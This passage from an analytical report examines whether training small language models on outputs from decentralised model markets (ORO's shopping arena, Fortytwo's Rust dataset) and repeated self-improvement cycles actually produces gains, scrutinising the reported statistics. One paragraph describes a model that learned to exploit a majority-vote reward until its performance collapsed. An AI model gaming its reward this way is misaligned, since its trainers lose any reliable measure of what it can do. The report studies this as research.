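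Some of the gain may also come from learning the answer format. Amico and colleagues dropped a separate reward for correct formatting because the format spread through the group almost immediately. Learning the format is useful, but a trainer could teach it with a few examples.

Gensyn also ran an open trial in which thousands of people contributed computers and models. The models borrowed at random, without the filter. Qwen2.5-0.5B still did better in the group than alone after about 175 rounds, which suggests that the filter isn't the only cause of the improvement. Qwen3-0.6B, a slightly larger and stronger model, did about equally well either way.

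### Sharing among unlike models

Liu and colleagues ran a closer test of what would happen in a mixed market. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics specialist, alongside Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a general model, on competition mathematics problems. Each model attempted every problem five times. The researchers compared three kinds of sharing with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Pooling all the attempts, the approach closest to SAPO, lowered the average accuracy of the two models. The stronger model benefited at times, but the weaker one learned poorly from text so unlike its own. Treating the other model's text as if the learner had written it was especially harmful. The specialist reached a final accuracy of 58% this way, compared with 69% when training corrected for the other model's probabilities. SAPO makes no such correction, but its eight models began as copies, so each could easily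 have written the others' answers. This may be why sharing helped in SAPO's experiment but did harm in this one, although the two also used different tasks and sharing rules.

Sharing only the scores was safer. Each model trained on its own attempts, which were judged partly against the other model's scores, and performed about as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning or slightly better.

The best method gave the learner the other model's answer only when the learner had failed all five attempts and the other model had succeeded. The learner then trained on one verified solution, with a small weight, alongside its normal reinforcement learning. The specialist scored 17.9 points higher than before training, and the general model 25.3 points higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone raised their scores by 16.9 and 21.5 points, so sharing answers added 1.0 and 3.8 points. Liu and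 colleagues trained each setup only once, so a difference of one point could easily be chance.

Pairing a Llama model with a Ministral model, which comes from a different company, produced much larger gains, at 10 to 30 points on several tests. These models may have had more to learn from each other. But the scoring required an exact answer format, and several of the models scored poorly under it before this training, so some of the improvement could be better formatting.

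The researchers also tried something closer to ordinary distillation, finishing reinforcement learning first and then fine-tuning each model on the other's correct answers. The specialist scored 8.1 points lower than with reinforcement learning alone, and the general model 6.9 points lower, even though a program had checked every answer. Both still scored well above their starting points. The fine-tuning used a different learning rate and changed only a small set of added weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. But it suggests that a trainer should be careful about fine-tuning an already capable student on every correct answer a market produces.

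A safer approach would be for the trainer to let the student attempt each question several times and buy answers only where it fails every time. This needs only text and a verifier, so it works with secret models and different tokenisers. It also costs less, because the trainer doesn't pay for solutions to problems the student can already solve.

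## Two networks that trained a model on their own outputs

ORO trained a student model to shop, and Fortytwo trained one to program in Rust, each using the outputs of its own network. Both companies report large gains over the original models, but neither ran the comparisons that would show whether the market caused them.

### The shopping race on subnet 15

ORO, which runs subnet 15 on Bittensor, took its task from an existing benchmark, *ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a shop with more than 2.5 million real products from the online retailer Lazada. A language model receives a request for something like men's sandals of a certain size, colour and style, and uses tools to search the catalogue and recommend a product. It succeeds only if the product meets every condition. Harder requests involve finding several products from one shop, or making the best use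 of a voucher within a budget.

Wang and colleagues also distilled a single teacher, GPT-4.1. It attempted 2,410 training requests, and they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the attempts that succeeded completely. On 900 test requests, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 18.0% to 43.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.7%. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 48.2%, only four requests fewer than Qwen3-4B.

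*Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) explains that ORO wanted to do the same with a market in place of GPT-4.1. Competitors submitted agents, which are programs that can call language models and the shop's tools. Agents that qualified raced each other on hidden problems, and a new leader was chosen daily. Each competitor could submit once every twelve hours, and ORO published the winner's code soon after the race so that others could build on it. ORO at first paid only the winner, but its *Changelog* records a later switch to paying the top half of finishers.

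Two scores determined an agent's result on each problem. A program checked whether the recommended product had the right price, delivery terms and attributes. A judge then read the whole trajectory and gave the agent's reasoning a coefficient from 0.3 to 1.0, which multiplied the first score. A correct recommendation with poor reasoning could therefore earn as little as 30% of the credit.

The judge was unreliable at first. ORO rotated between several judge models and found a scoring bias of 25 to 29 points, which made an agent's rank depend on when its owner submitted it. ORO dropped two of the models within about a month of opening the arena. The judge's coefficient later determined which trajectories could enter the training set. An earlier version of the study by Bansal and colleagues dates the training data to roughly the first 40 days, so some of it was probably selected using biased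 scores, unless ORO rescored those trajectories.

ORO took more care over the test problems. It grouped problems that differed only in wording or in the order of their conditions, and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set, so a student couldn't do well on the test by recognising reworded copies of problems it had memorised in training.

### Why most of the race records were useless for training

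Most of the winning agents were scripts that hardly used a language model. Bansal and colleagues examined one winner closely. It was a Python script of about 1,850 lines that chose the searches and made all the calls to the shop's tools. It used a language model only to classify the request, judge how well a product matched, and explain the recommendation.

Scripts have an advantage at this task because the catalogue is fixed and the kinds of request are known in advance. A programmer can write code that tries ten search phrases, checks every price and calculates a voucher correctly each time. A language model that chooses every step can lose track. Wang and colleagues describe a request for four knitting products from one shop, where GPT-4.1 stopped after finding three. The scripts outscored ORO's model-driven example agent on every quality measure that ORO checked.

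Records from scripts are poor training data because the model's text doesn't include the important decisions. A shopping model has to learn what to search for next after seeing a page of results. In a script, Python code makes that decision, and the language model writes only labels and explanations. A student trained on these records would learn to classify requests and describe products without learning to find them.

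Bansal and colleagues therefore kept only trajectories in which the language model itself chose the tool calls. The subnet produced 12,000 to 27,000 trajectories a day, but only a small minority qualified, and these came from ORO's example agent or direct copies of it. This removed much of the variety that the market was supposed to provide, because the competitors had put most of their inventions into scripts. The student learned instead from variations on the agent that ORO had given everyone at the start.

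ORO's other filters were sensible. It dropped trajectories with a low reasoning coefficient, then those with broken formatting, missing tool responses or no recommendation. It then chose one or two of the remaining trajectories per problem, preferring those in which the agent reworded its searches and checked a product before recommending it. When trajectories tied, it chose ones with different sequences of tool calls.

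Bansal and colleagues suggest two ways to use more of the records. A strong outside model could rewrite a script's record as if a language model had made the decisions, keeping the real tool calls and results. But the reasoning would then come from the outside model, which might invent reasons for choices that the code made by a fixed rule. ORO could instead give extra points to agents whose language model makes the tool calls. This would produce more usable records, but ORO would currently be paying more for agents that are worse at shopping.

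### Training on Claude's answers as well

The student started as Qwen3-4B, as did Wang and colleagues' student. ORO first fine-tuned it on the selected race records. The student then attempted each training problem eight times, and ORO fine-tuned it again on a mixture of race records and the student's own perfect answers. ORO next used answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had attempted 498 training problems and solved about 210.

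ORO tested the results on 75 held-out problems and, in most cases, on another set of 90.

| Model or training stage | 75 problems | 90 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Race records and the student's own successes | 34.7% | 25.6% |
| Claude's answers added | 34.7% | 33.3% |
| More voucher problems among Claude's answers | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| Final student | 42.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.0% | not given |
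| Top competitor | 77.3% | about 65% |

In its web summary of *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive*, ORO describes the training differently: "We trained it on ORO subnet traces alone, no synthetic data." This is wrong for the 42.7% model that ORO advertises there. Even the 34.7% model had trained on its own generated answers. Only the first stage of training fits that description, and Bansal and colleagues do not give its score.

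In *How we use your data*, ORO calls its data "real rather than synthetic" because competitors wrote the agents to earn money. But language models wrote the text that the student learned from, so it is still synthetic in the usual sense. The competitors' incentives may make the text more useful.

The amount of training data is also unclear. Bansal and colleagues describe it as a small fraction of one day's output. The datasets that ORO released on Hugging Face have "18k" and "15k" in their names, which seems closer to a whole day's output. Both could be accurate if the 15,000 examples are single steps, since one trajectory contains many steps.

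Two further kinds of training did not raise the final score. A preference method called KTO left it at 32 of 75. Bansal and colleagues say that KTO moved the student's ability from product searches to vouchers, but the percentages correspond to solving one more voucher problem and one fewer product problem.

Reinforcement learning also failed to produce more correct recommendations. Rewarding only complete success gave the student too little to learn from. ORO then added a reward for making the same tool calls as Claude. Within 20 steps, the student's partial score rose from 0.02 to 0.42 and it stopped inventing product numbers, but it still found no exact matches during that run. The starting score of 0.02 is strange for a model that could solve 32 of 75 test problems. The training setup may have differed from the test, in which case part of the rise came from the student adjusting to that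 setup.

### How much the 42.7% means

The standard error of the final score is $\sqrt{0.427 \times 0.573 / 75}$, or 5.7 points, so the 95% margin is about 11 points either way. That range includes GPT-5.5's score, the student's score before it was trained on Claude's answers, and both published scores for training on GPT-4.1's answers.

Bansal and colleagues describe 42.7% as "within single-problem noise" of the published 43.6%. The scores are less than one problem apart, but the uncertainty is much larger than that. Even if the two tests were otherwise identical, the market's data could be anywhere from about 12 points worse than GPT-4.1's to 11 points better.

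Two versions of the student are easier to compare because they answered the same problems. The final version solved six more than the version without Claude's answers. If it solved every problem the other version solved, plus six more, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it solved ten that the other version missed but failed four that the other version solved, the figure would be 18%. ORO could settle this by publishing the results for each problem. The number solved in the set of 90 rose similarly, from 23 to 32, so Claude's answers probably helped.

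A difference between the tests might explain the whole 24.7-point gain over Qwen3-4B, though sampling error cannot. ORO took Qwen3-4B's score of 18.0% from Wang and colleagues and did not run the original model on its own test. ORO's test harness, the software that connects a model to the shop, has three extra tools for checking a product's attributes, finding more products from the same shop, and doing voucher arithmetic. These could make the harder requests easier for any model that knows how to use them. Bansal and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different harnesses.

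ORO's test also leaves out the questions that require outside knowledge, but this makes little difference. Without those questions, the published scores would be 17.9% for the untouched model, 41.7% after fine-tuning and 49.1% after reinforcement learning.

It's hard to tell which test is harder. GPT-5.5 scored 38.7% on ORO's version, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 48.2% on the original, which suggests that ORO's version is harder or suits GPT-5.5 badly. But Claude solved 64% of the 75 test problems and only about 42% of the training problems in the same harness. The gap is more than three standard errors, so the test set was probably easier than the training set, perhaps because it had fewer voucher problems. Running the original Qwen3-4B on the 75 problems would take a few hours at most and remove most of this uncertainty.

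The student's score also depended on how it was tested. When ORO let it attempt each of the 75 problems eight times, it solved 53.3% of them at least once but succeeded on only 34.8% of attempts. With the same settings, we would expect about 26 successes in the headline test, give or take three, so the 32 it achieved would be lucky. It is more likely that the headline test used sampling that was less random. Either way, a customer using the repeated test's settings would see a success rate closer to 35% than to 43%.

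ORO has decided that short tests are too noisy for ranking competitors. It doubled each race from 30 problems to 60 and later began choosing the leader from three races together (180 problems). It has also corrected the grader several times, for example to accept British spellings and plurals, so scores from different months are hard to compare.

By late September 2026 ORO had replaced ShoppingBench with its own ORO Bench, which has seven kinds of shopping task. Agents now learn which tools they have only when a task begins, which should make fixed scripts harder to write. By 24 October ORO had scored 4.8 million combinations of agent and task and was offering data and training environments to other developers. Its research page lists three reports. Going by the changelog's descriptions, only the one on ShoppingBench covers training a model on the competition's trajectories.

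### Fortytwo's Rust model

Rust's compiler enforces strict rules about how a program uses memory. The language is difficult for models, partly because their training data contains less of it than of Python. *Strand-Rust-Coder-v1* (2025) describes how Fortytwo's network generated exercises from the source code of 2,383 popular Rust packages. The exercises covered 15 kinds of task, including writing code, finding bugs and naming variables. Participants used the network's peer ranking to score one another's exercises from 0 to 1. The network kept those that scored above 0.7 and reviewed borderline ones again.

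Of the 200,000 initial examples, 191,233 remained. Fortytwo set aside 225 for testing and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, on the other 191,008. It saved several versions during training and chose the one from step 1,200, before the end of the first pass through the data.

| Test | Original model | Step 1,200 | Step 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortytwo's held-out set | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
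| RustEvo2 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| HumanEval-Rust | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The first two gains are too large to be chance. With 225 examples, the rise of 14 points is about three standard errors, and the rise of 13 points on the 490 problems of RustEvo2 is more than four. The fall of two points on HumanEval-Rust amounts to about three of its 164 problems and could easily be noise. Fortytwo deserves some credit for choosing the earlier version, since the later one scored higher on Fortytwo's own test but slightly lower on the others.

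The held-out set favours the student because the same process produced both it and the training set. The training set has about 80 examples per package, so unless Fortytwo kept whole packages out of training, the student had already trained on the code behind most test questions. RustEvo2 is better evidence because other researchers wrote it.

### Where the Rust gains came from

The student improved unevenly on Fortytwo's test. Its score rose from 0.00 to 0.51 for writing tests, from 0.27 to 0.63 for predicting how to use a package's functions, and from 0.40 to 0.80 for summarising code. Its score for writing code, the task most people would want the model for, rose only from 0.40 to 0.49. Its scores fell from 0.09 to 0.00 for bug detection and from 0.07 to 0.06 for optimisation.

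An even split would give each kind of task only 15 test examples, so each of the two falls could come from a single example. Surprisingly, the student still solved none of the bug detection test cases after training on 12,765 examples of that task. The two tasks with the largest gains in code and tests, writing tests and predicting function use, had 3,180 and 490 training examples. If more data were the main cause of the gains, we would expect the opposite pattern.

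Some of these gains more likely came from learning the answer format. A coding model with 14 billion parameters surely knows something about writing tests, so a score of zero suggests that its answers did not fit what the grader expected. If the categories count equally, test writing alone contributed about a quarter of the overall gain. In Fortytwo's results for other companies' models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.24 on HumanEval-Rust while most of the others scored above 0.8. Such a large gap on short problems probably also reflects formatting more than skill.

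Fortytwo labels all these scores as pass rates on unit tests, but a Claude model judged the names and summaries, and predictions of function use earned points for resembling the reference text. About 59% of the training examples involve naming, describing or reviewing code, so the student also had a lot of practice at matching the style of the references.

Fortytwo published scores for only nine of the 15 tasks. If the categories count equally and the scores refer to the chosen version, the average on the other six rose from about 0.28 to 0.33, a much smaller improvement than on the nine published tasks.

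The source code itself may explain the gain on RustEvo2, which tests whether a model can keep up with changes to Rust's programming interfaces. Fortytwo's participants could see 2,383 real packages while writing the examples, and the student could learn about newer functions from the code they quoted. A single model with the same packages might have produced equally useful examples, and training the student directly on the packages might have helped just as much.

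We also can't tell how strict the peer ranking was. Fortytwo reports that 73.2% of examples passed peer review, but it kept 191,233 of 200,000, which is 95.6%. Perhaps a first review cut about 273,000 examples to 200,000, and a second kept 95.6% of those. In that case, the two reviews together removed about 30% of the examples. If there was only one review and it removed about 4%, ranking can't have improved the training data much.

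Checking many of the tasks with a compiler would have taken less compute. Fortytwo ran one and found that 94.3% of the examples it tested compiled, but it seems to have recorded this rate only as a measure of quality and not discarded the examples that failed.

### Training a model on its own answers

A student can improve a lot by training on its own unchecked answers, although both projects assume that it improves because it learns from better or more varied teachers. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) showed this at Apple in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They gave a model about 10,000 programming problems, took one answer to each, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. They removed only empty answers and single-line stubs, without checking whether any program worked.

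Qwen3-30B-Instruct's success rate on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent competition problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, closer in size to ORO's student, went from 34.0% to 41.5%. All six models in the study improved, though two gained less than 3.5 points.

The explanation depends on how a model samples tokens. At some points in a program, which the researchers call locks, only one token is correct. At other points, called forks, several choices could lead to a working program, such as a loop or a recursive function. The model uses the same temperature throughout, and a temperature that is good for locks is usually bad for forks.

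Suppose a program has 100 locks, and the model picks the right token at each with probability 0.99. It gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results. This raises the chance of picking the right token at each lock to 0.9999, and the chance of getting all 100 right to 99%. But at a fork where the model gives two approaches probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the same change makes them 0.94 and 0.06. If only the second approach works for this problem, the model now seldom tries it.

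Self-distillation can make a model more accurate at locks, where only one token is right, without reducing variety as much at forks, where several tokens are good. The model writes its training answers at a raised temperature, but the sampler cuts off the least probable tokens. At a lock, this removes nearly every token except the right one. At a fork, it leaves several good options, and the raised temperature makes their probabilities more equal. After training on these answers, the model makes fewer slips and still tries different approaches. On hard problems, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

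Changing the temperature of the original model raised its score only about a tenth as much as training did, to 43.5% at best. Training had therefore altered the probabilities in a way that no single temperature setting could. In another test, Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature so far that about 62% of the training answers contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish. The model still improved by 5.7 points, which makes it hard to argue that the gains came from learning correct solutions.

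The size of the gain depends on the temperatures and the problems used. Zhang and colleagues searched for good temperatures on the same benchmark used for the headline result, and the best run in that search reached 49.7%. On an earlier set of 374 problems, the 30-billion-parameter model gained 8.5 points instead of 12.9. Competition programming may also suit the method unusually well, because a single wrong token can ruin a program.

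Even so, gains of 6 to 13 points are about as large as those that ORO and Fortytwo want to attribute to their markets. ORO's second stage even had much the same components, since the student trained on its own answers, sampled with the least probable tokens excluded. Fortytwo's 14-point gain on its own test is only slightly larger than Apple's largest gain. Self-distillation is less likely to explain the gain on RustEvo2, because a model cannot use its own answers to learn about functions it has never seen. For a fair comparison, the student would have to write its own exercises with access to the same Rust packages.

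### The missing comparisons

The other missing control is a student trained on the outputs of the best single generator. For ORO, the closest comparison is Wang and colleagues' work with GPT-4.1, which gave about the same result as the market, though on a different test. Fortytwo suggests that a single model would produce repetitive data with more errors, but it did not train a student on such data to test this. It also did not name the models its participants ran, so other researchers cannot easily run the test themselves.

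A fair comparison needs equal budgets. At the 40-to-1 cost that Larin and colleagues report for peer ranking, Fortytwo could have bought 40 examples from one model for each example it sent through the network, discarded those that failed to compile, and kept a varied selection of the rest. To justify its cost, the market has to produce better training data than that larger, better-filtered pool.

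A convincing experiment would train the same original model on several kinds of data, while keeping the prompts, the number of training tokens and the test harness the same.

| Training data | What a gain over the previous row would show |
|---|---|
| None | Starting point |
| The student's own unfiltered answers | Fewer slips and a better grasp of the answer format |
| The student's own answers after filtering | The filter helps |
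| The best single generator's answers after filtering | The teacher adds something the student lacked |
| The market's answers after filtering | Having many generators helps |

ORO never measured the first row on its own test, and its 34.7% model mixes the third row with the fifth. Fortytwo measured only the first and last rows, so its 14-point gain is the sum of all four steps, and the last step could be zero or negative.

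The last step is also likely to be the smallest, so measuring it takes the most test problems. At success rates around 43%, a five-point difference between two models reaches two standard errors only with about 800 problems. Testing both models on the same problems would reduce this number somewhat. The trainer should also repeat each training run with different random seeds, because two students trained on identical data can score a few points apart.

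ORO has enough evaluation capacity for such a test. It added 19,866 new combinations of agent and task on 23 October, so running all five students on 800 problems would take about a fifth as many evaluations as it added that day.

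## Repeating the cycle and whether capability compounds

Training a student once on a market's outputs gives a one-time gain. Fortytwo and ORO both expect capability to keep growing if the process is repeated, because each student improves the market and the improved market's outputs then train a better student.

### The loops that Fortytwo and ORO describe

Fortytwo calls its network a "self-evolving swarm". The network generates training data on one subject, Fortytwo trains a small specialist model on that data, and operators can then run the specialist on their own nodes. Fortytwo expects every new specialist to add accuracy and diversity, and to make the network "more capable with every cycle". According to Fortytwo's *Rust Synthetic Dataset Build* (2025), this happens without anyone retraining a single large model.

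A network that acquires a Rust specialist, then a legal one and a medical one, can answer more kinds of question well even if no specialist helps to train another. In that case, its capability grows one subject at a time. For capability to compound, the Rust model would have to improve the data that trains the next model.

ORO describes a cycle in which competitors submit better agents, which produce better trajectories, which train a better model, which then "raises the bar for the next round of submissions". Bansal and colleagues describe the same cycle, with the student re-entering subnet 15 as a competitor.

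The last step is doubtful. ORO's student scored far below the top competitor (42.7% against 77.3%), so it would put no pressure on the leaders. ORO could instead build the student into its example agent, the source of nearly all its usable trajectories. But the second training set would then consist largely of the student's own successful attempts, and the market would contribute little.

### The search for a second cycle

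As of early December 2026, no network appears to have published results from a second full cycle.

Fortytwo has come closest to repeating the cycle. Its participants wrote the 200,000 Rust examples between 27 August and 5 September 2025, and on 17 October Fortytwo added the finished model to the list that operators choose from. This completed the four steps once, although Fortytwo has not reported how many operators run the model or how often its answers win. The changelog up to April 2026 lists no second Fortytwo model, but it lists at least six new models from outside developers between November and January, including Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7-Flash.

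In a discussion on Hugging Face, Fortytwo wrote that it plans a new version of the Rust model, with a larger dataset "generated with newer models on our network". If that version is better, most of the improvement may come from outside developers' work on those newer models.

In late July 2026, ORO's only collection of models on Hugging Face was the one from its June study. ORO's training site has a table for weekly runs, so further cycles may be under way, but the site shows no public results.

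Some Bittensor contests repeat every few minutes but are not cycles in this sense. In Distil's contest, for example, the students' outputs never became training data for the next student.

### How much repeated cycles can add

A simple model shows what compounding requires. Suppose the selected outputs score $g$ points higher than the student on the same questions, and training captures a share $c$ of that lead. The cycle then adds $c \times g$ points. With a lead of 10 points and a share of 0.6, the student gains 6 points. If the lead halves every cycle, the next gains are 3 and 1.5, and the total over any number of cycles is at most

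$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = \frac{0.6 \times 10}{1 - 0.5} = 12.$$

The first three cycles provide 10.5 of those 12 points.

Halving is actually a slightly generous assumption. After the first cycle the student is 6 points better, so if the selected outputs are no better than before, the lead falls from 10 to 4. The gains are then 6, 2.4 and 0.96, and they add up to 10, which is just the original lead. Better training gets the student there sooner but no further. If the selected outputs improve by $s$ points during a cycle, the next lead is

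$$g_{\text{next}} = (1-c)\,g + s.$$

The lead stays at 10 only if $s$ is 6, which means the market must improve by as much as the student does in every cycle.

Returning the student to the network as a generator might supply some of this improvement. But if it is one of 256 generators that answer equally often, it writes only about 0.4% of the answers, and a good filter will rarely choose them when other generators are better at the same questions. The student helps the next cycle mainly if it solves problems that the others can't, or if other operators download it and build something better.

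The share $c$ also matters, because a market can improve quickly while producing little that a student can learn from. ORO's student learned nothing from the scripts behind most of the winning agents, so the gap between it and the top competitor may overstate the room for further cycles.

### AlphaZero and Christiano's proposal

The clearest success of this kind of loop is in board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) and its successor AlphaZero learned without any human games. A neural network suggests moves, and a search program uses the network to explore many continuations before choosing a move. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then teaches the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner. The next search uses the improved network, so it is stronger too.

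Search kept the full program's lead over its bare network from shrinking. After 29 million games of self-play, DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it. On the Elo scale, that gap means the bare network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, and because the program plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate it does.

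Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a similar loop, called iterated distillation and amplification, for questions with no built-in score. In the amplification step, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to several copies of a model, and combines the replies. The person and the copies together should do better than a single copy. The distillation step trains a new model to give the combined answer directly, and the next round uses copies of this new model. Christiano's main aim was safety, since the method might train models on tasks too hard for a person to judge while keeping the models in line with what the person wants. In 2018 Christiano and two colleagues tried it on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and the models learned to solve them without seeing the right answers to the hard questions.

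In Christiano's scheme, the amplified system improves automatically because every copy improves when the model does. A market of generators can also serve as the amplifier, but most of its generators belong to other people and don't change when someone trains a student.

Amplification also depends on how well questions can be split into parts. If a question has ten parts and the model gets each part right 95% of the time, the combined answer is right only 60% of the time. Splitting therefore helps if the model would otherwise get the question right 20% of the time, but hurts if it would get it right 80% of the time. Most subnets instead collect many answers to the whole question, which helps only if at least one generator can already answer it.

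### What could keep the lead from shrinking

Making several attempts at each problem is the nearest thing a language model has to AlphaZero's search, but it requires a verifier to pick out the correct answers. Suppose a student always solves 40 of 100 problems, has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each of another 30, and never solves the last 30. With one attempt per problem, it gets 49 right on average. With eight attempts and a perfect verifier, it gets about 68, a gain of 19. If training then raises the 30% chance to 80%, the student averages 64 with one attempt and about 70 with eight. The gain falls to 6 because extra attempts don't help with the 30 problems the student never solves.

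Extra attempts can solve some harder problems, but the number needed rises steeply with difficulty. If the student has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 64 attempts have a 6% chance of finding a solution, and 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance. A market can sometimes find one in fewer attempts, because a problem that is nearly impossible for the student may be routine for another generator.

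When the student has nothing left to learn from easy tasks, harder ones restore the lead, provided they aren't too hard. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) analyses single rounds and stresses how much depends on the finite number of answers that pass the filter. With 10,000 attempts, a student that succeeds half the time gets 5,000 examples, and one that succeeds 1% of the time gets 100. It therefore makes sense to raise the difficulty gradually. Somebody also has to write the tasks and their checks, and language has no equivalent of a Go opponent that improves automatically.

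New participants can bring in models that the market didn't have before. This may be the most dependable source of improvement for Fortytwo, since outside developers keep releasing better open models. But if the network improves because Moonshot releases a new version of Kimi, its capability isn't compounding, as it would have improved just as much without training a student.

New data from the world also adds information that no generator had, as the source code of real packages probably did for Fortytwo's Rust model. A shopping network could learn from new catalogues, and a coding network from programs that fail in use. The gains can continue as long as new information keeps arriving.

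The best argument for a market is that it pays people to look for all of these things. Operators try new models, write better tools and spend their own money on search. Their effort could therefore keep $s$ above zero, which a model trained only on its own outputs cannot do. Nobody has measured whether it does so fast enough, or whether the improvements take a form that a student can learn from.

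### Gains from round to round

In most experiments with several rounds, one model trains on its own answers. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote ten solutions to every training problem, and a program discarded those with wrong final answers. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of the remaining solutions, at most one per problem. They then threw that data away and had the new model write the next set, so later rounds didn't benefit from a growing dataset.

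The table shows how two of Google's Gemma 2 models did on 500 school mathematics questions from GSM8K. It gives the percentage answered correctly on a single attempt and the percentage with at least one correct answer in 20 attempts.

| Round | 2B, one attempt | 2B, 20 attempts | 9B, one attempt | 9B, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 41.9 | 76.0 | 66.4 | 88.4 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 90.0 |
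| 2 | 56.0 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 89.4 |
| 3 | 56.9 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 90.2 |
| 4 | 57.6 | 83.2 | not run | not run |

The smaller model gained 10.6, 3.5, 0.9 and 0.7 points over four rounds, for a total of 15.7. This is close to the simple model in which the lead shrinks by two thirds each round, which would give a total of 15.9 points if the rounds continued forever. The larger model made nearly all of its gain in the first round. On CodeContests, a much harder set of programming problems, the 9B model went from 5.1% to 7.3%, then 7.6% and 7.9%.

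Even so, repeating the process worked better than doing it once with the same total number of examples. One round with 6,000 examples brought the 2B model to 51.6%, whereas three rounds with 2,000 each brought it to 56.9%. With 4,000 examples in total, the difference was smaller, at 54.8% for a single round and 56.0% for repeated rounds. Repeating the process took more computation because the model had to write new solutions each round.

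The filter accounted for most of the first gain. Training on 2,000 unfiltered answers raised the score only from 41.9% to 45.1%, and lowered the score for 20 attempts from 76.0% to 71.6%. So although Costello and colleagues describe the model as learning from its own data, the known answers supplied information that the model didn't have.

Other experiments show the same shrinking gains, sometimes followed by a decline. *Better, Faster* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for five rounds and tested it on medical exam questions. Two established methods, STaR and ReST-EM, improved the model at first and then made it worse. The researchers suspect overfitting to easy examples. Their own method collected more hard examples and improved the model in every round, though by less each time.

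*ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to rewrite mathematical proofs so that they were shorter, more modular or less dependent on other results. The dependency score peaked in the second round, and the length and modularity scores peaked in the third. Later rounds produced fewer new kinds of improvement, perhaps because the model had already learned the common ones.

Putting more compute into the same loop doesn't seem to help much either. *StudyBench* (2026) ran five self-improvement methods on Qwen3-8B, using from 8 to 614 GPU-hours. Some methods changed the model's weights and others only its prompts or notes, but all five levelled off. The researchers ran one method, ACE, with three different random seeds, and each time its score jumped early and then stopped improving. It made no clear progress after 8.5 of its 62.5 GPU-hours. R-Zero, in which one copy of the model sets problems for another,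 used the most compute, but a method that used less reached the best final score (44.3%). This is discouraging for the idea that a model can invent its own harder tasks.

Using several different models may delay the plateau. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) starts with copies of one model and has them answer questions and criticise one another. Each copy then trains on its own share of the results, so the copies specialise instead of converging on one style. The group could improve over more rounds than a single model training on its own answers. This is the most encouraging result for a market, although one team controlled all of the copies and decided what each would learn. If independent operators all downloaded the latest winner, their models would become more alike.

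Mixture-of-Agents Alignment, a 2025 method from researchers at Together AI and several universities, is closer to distilling a market. Several open models jointly write the training answers and help to rank them. Training on this data raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts, from 19.5% to 48.3%. The strongest model in the mixture also improved when the researchers trained it on the group's answers, which is the kind of gain the first cycle needs. But the result comes from a single pass, so it doesn't show how much a second would add.

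### When checking is easier than answering

A model can learn from its own answers without outside help only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. The gap is large for a sudoku, which is hard to solve but easy to check, and small for an obscure historical date, because checking the date without outside help requires the same fact as producing it.

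Self-checking is most useful to a model of middling ability. Suppose a model accepts 60% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, then trains on the answers it accepts. If it starts at 30% accuracy, $0.18/(0.18+0.14)$, or 56%, of the accepted answers are correct, which is 26 points above its starting accuracy. If it starts at 8%, only 21% of them are correct, so most of its training examples are wrong. If it starts at 95%, 98% of them are correct, but there is little left to gain.

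*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people, using the models' own judgements, and then tested them on puzzles with up to eight. The 1-billion-parameter model's score barely rose, from 7.8% to 8.4%. The 4-billion model improved by 31% relative to its starting score, and the 12-billion model came close to the score of a 27-billion model. The researchers estimate that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its own checking does more good than harm. This figure is rough because it is based on so few model sizes, and it probably differs for other tasks.

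Self-checking can also get worse with repetition. A trainer without known answers may reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, but a model can earn that reward by always giving the same answer, even a wrong one. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which this reward improved both the model and the quality of its votes for a while, until the model learned to exploit it and performance suddenly collapsed.

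The same survey describes a more encouraging theoretical result, a proof that repeated training on successful reasoning converges to the best possible policy, even if some faulty steps get through, as long as the starting model is good enough. But it also cites experiments in which self-improving models levelled off well short of models trained with correct labels. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". This fits the experiments above, most of which used small models and fixed sets of tasks.

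A market could have a wider gap than a single model, since one generator may detect another's mistakes. Errors that the models have in common limit this advantage. An outside verifier does not share those errors, so repeated cycles have the best chance in areas such as code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

### New ability or fewer mistakes

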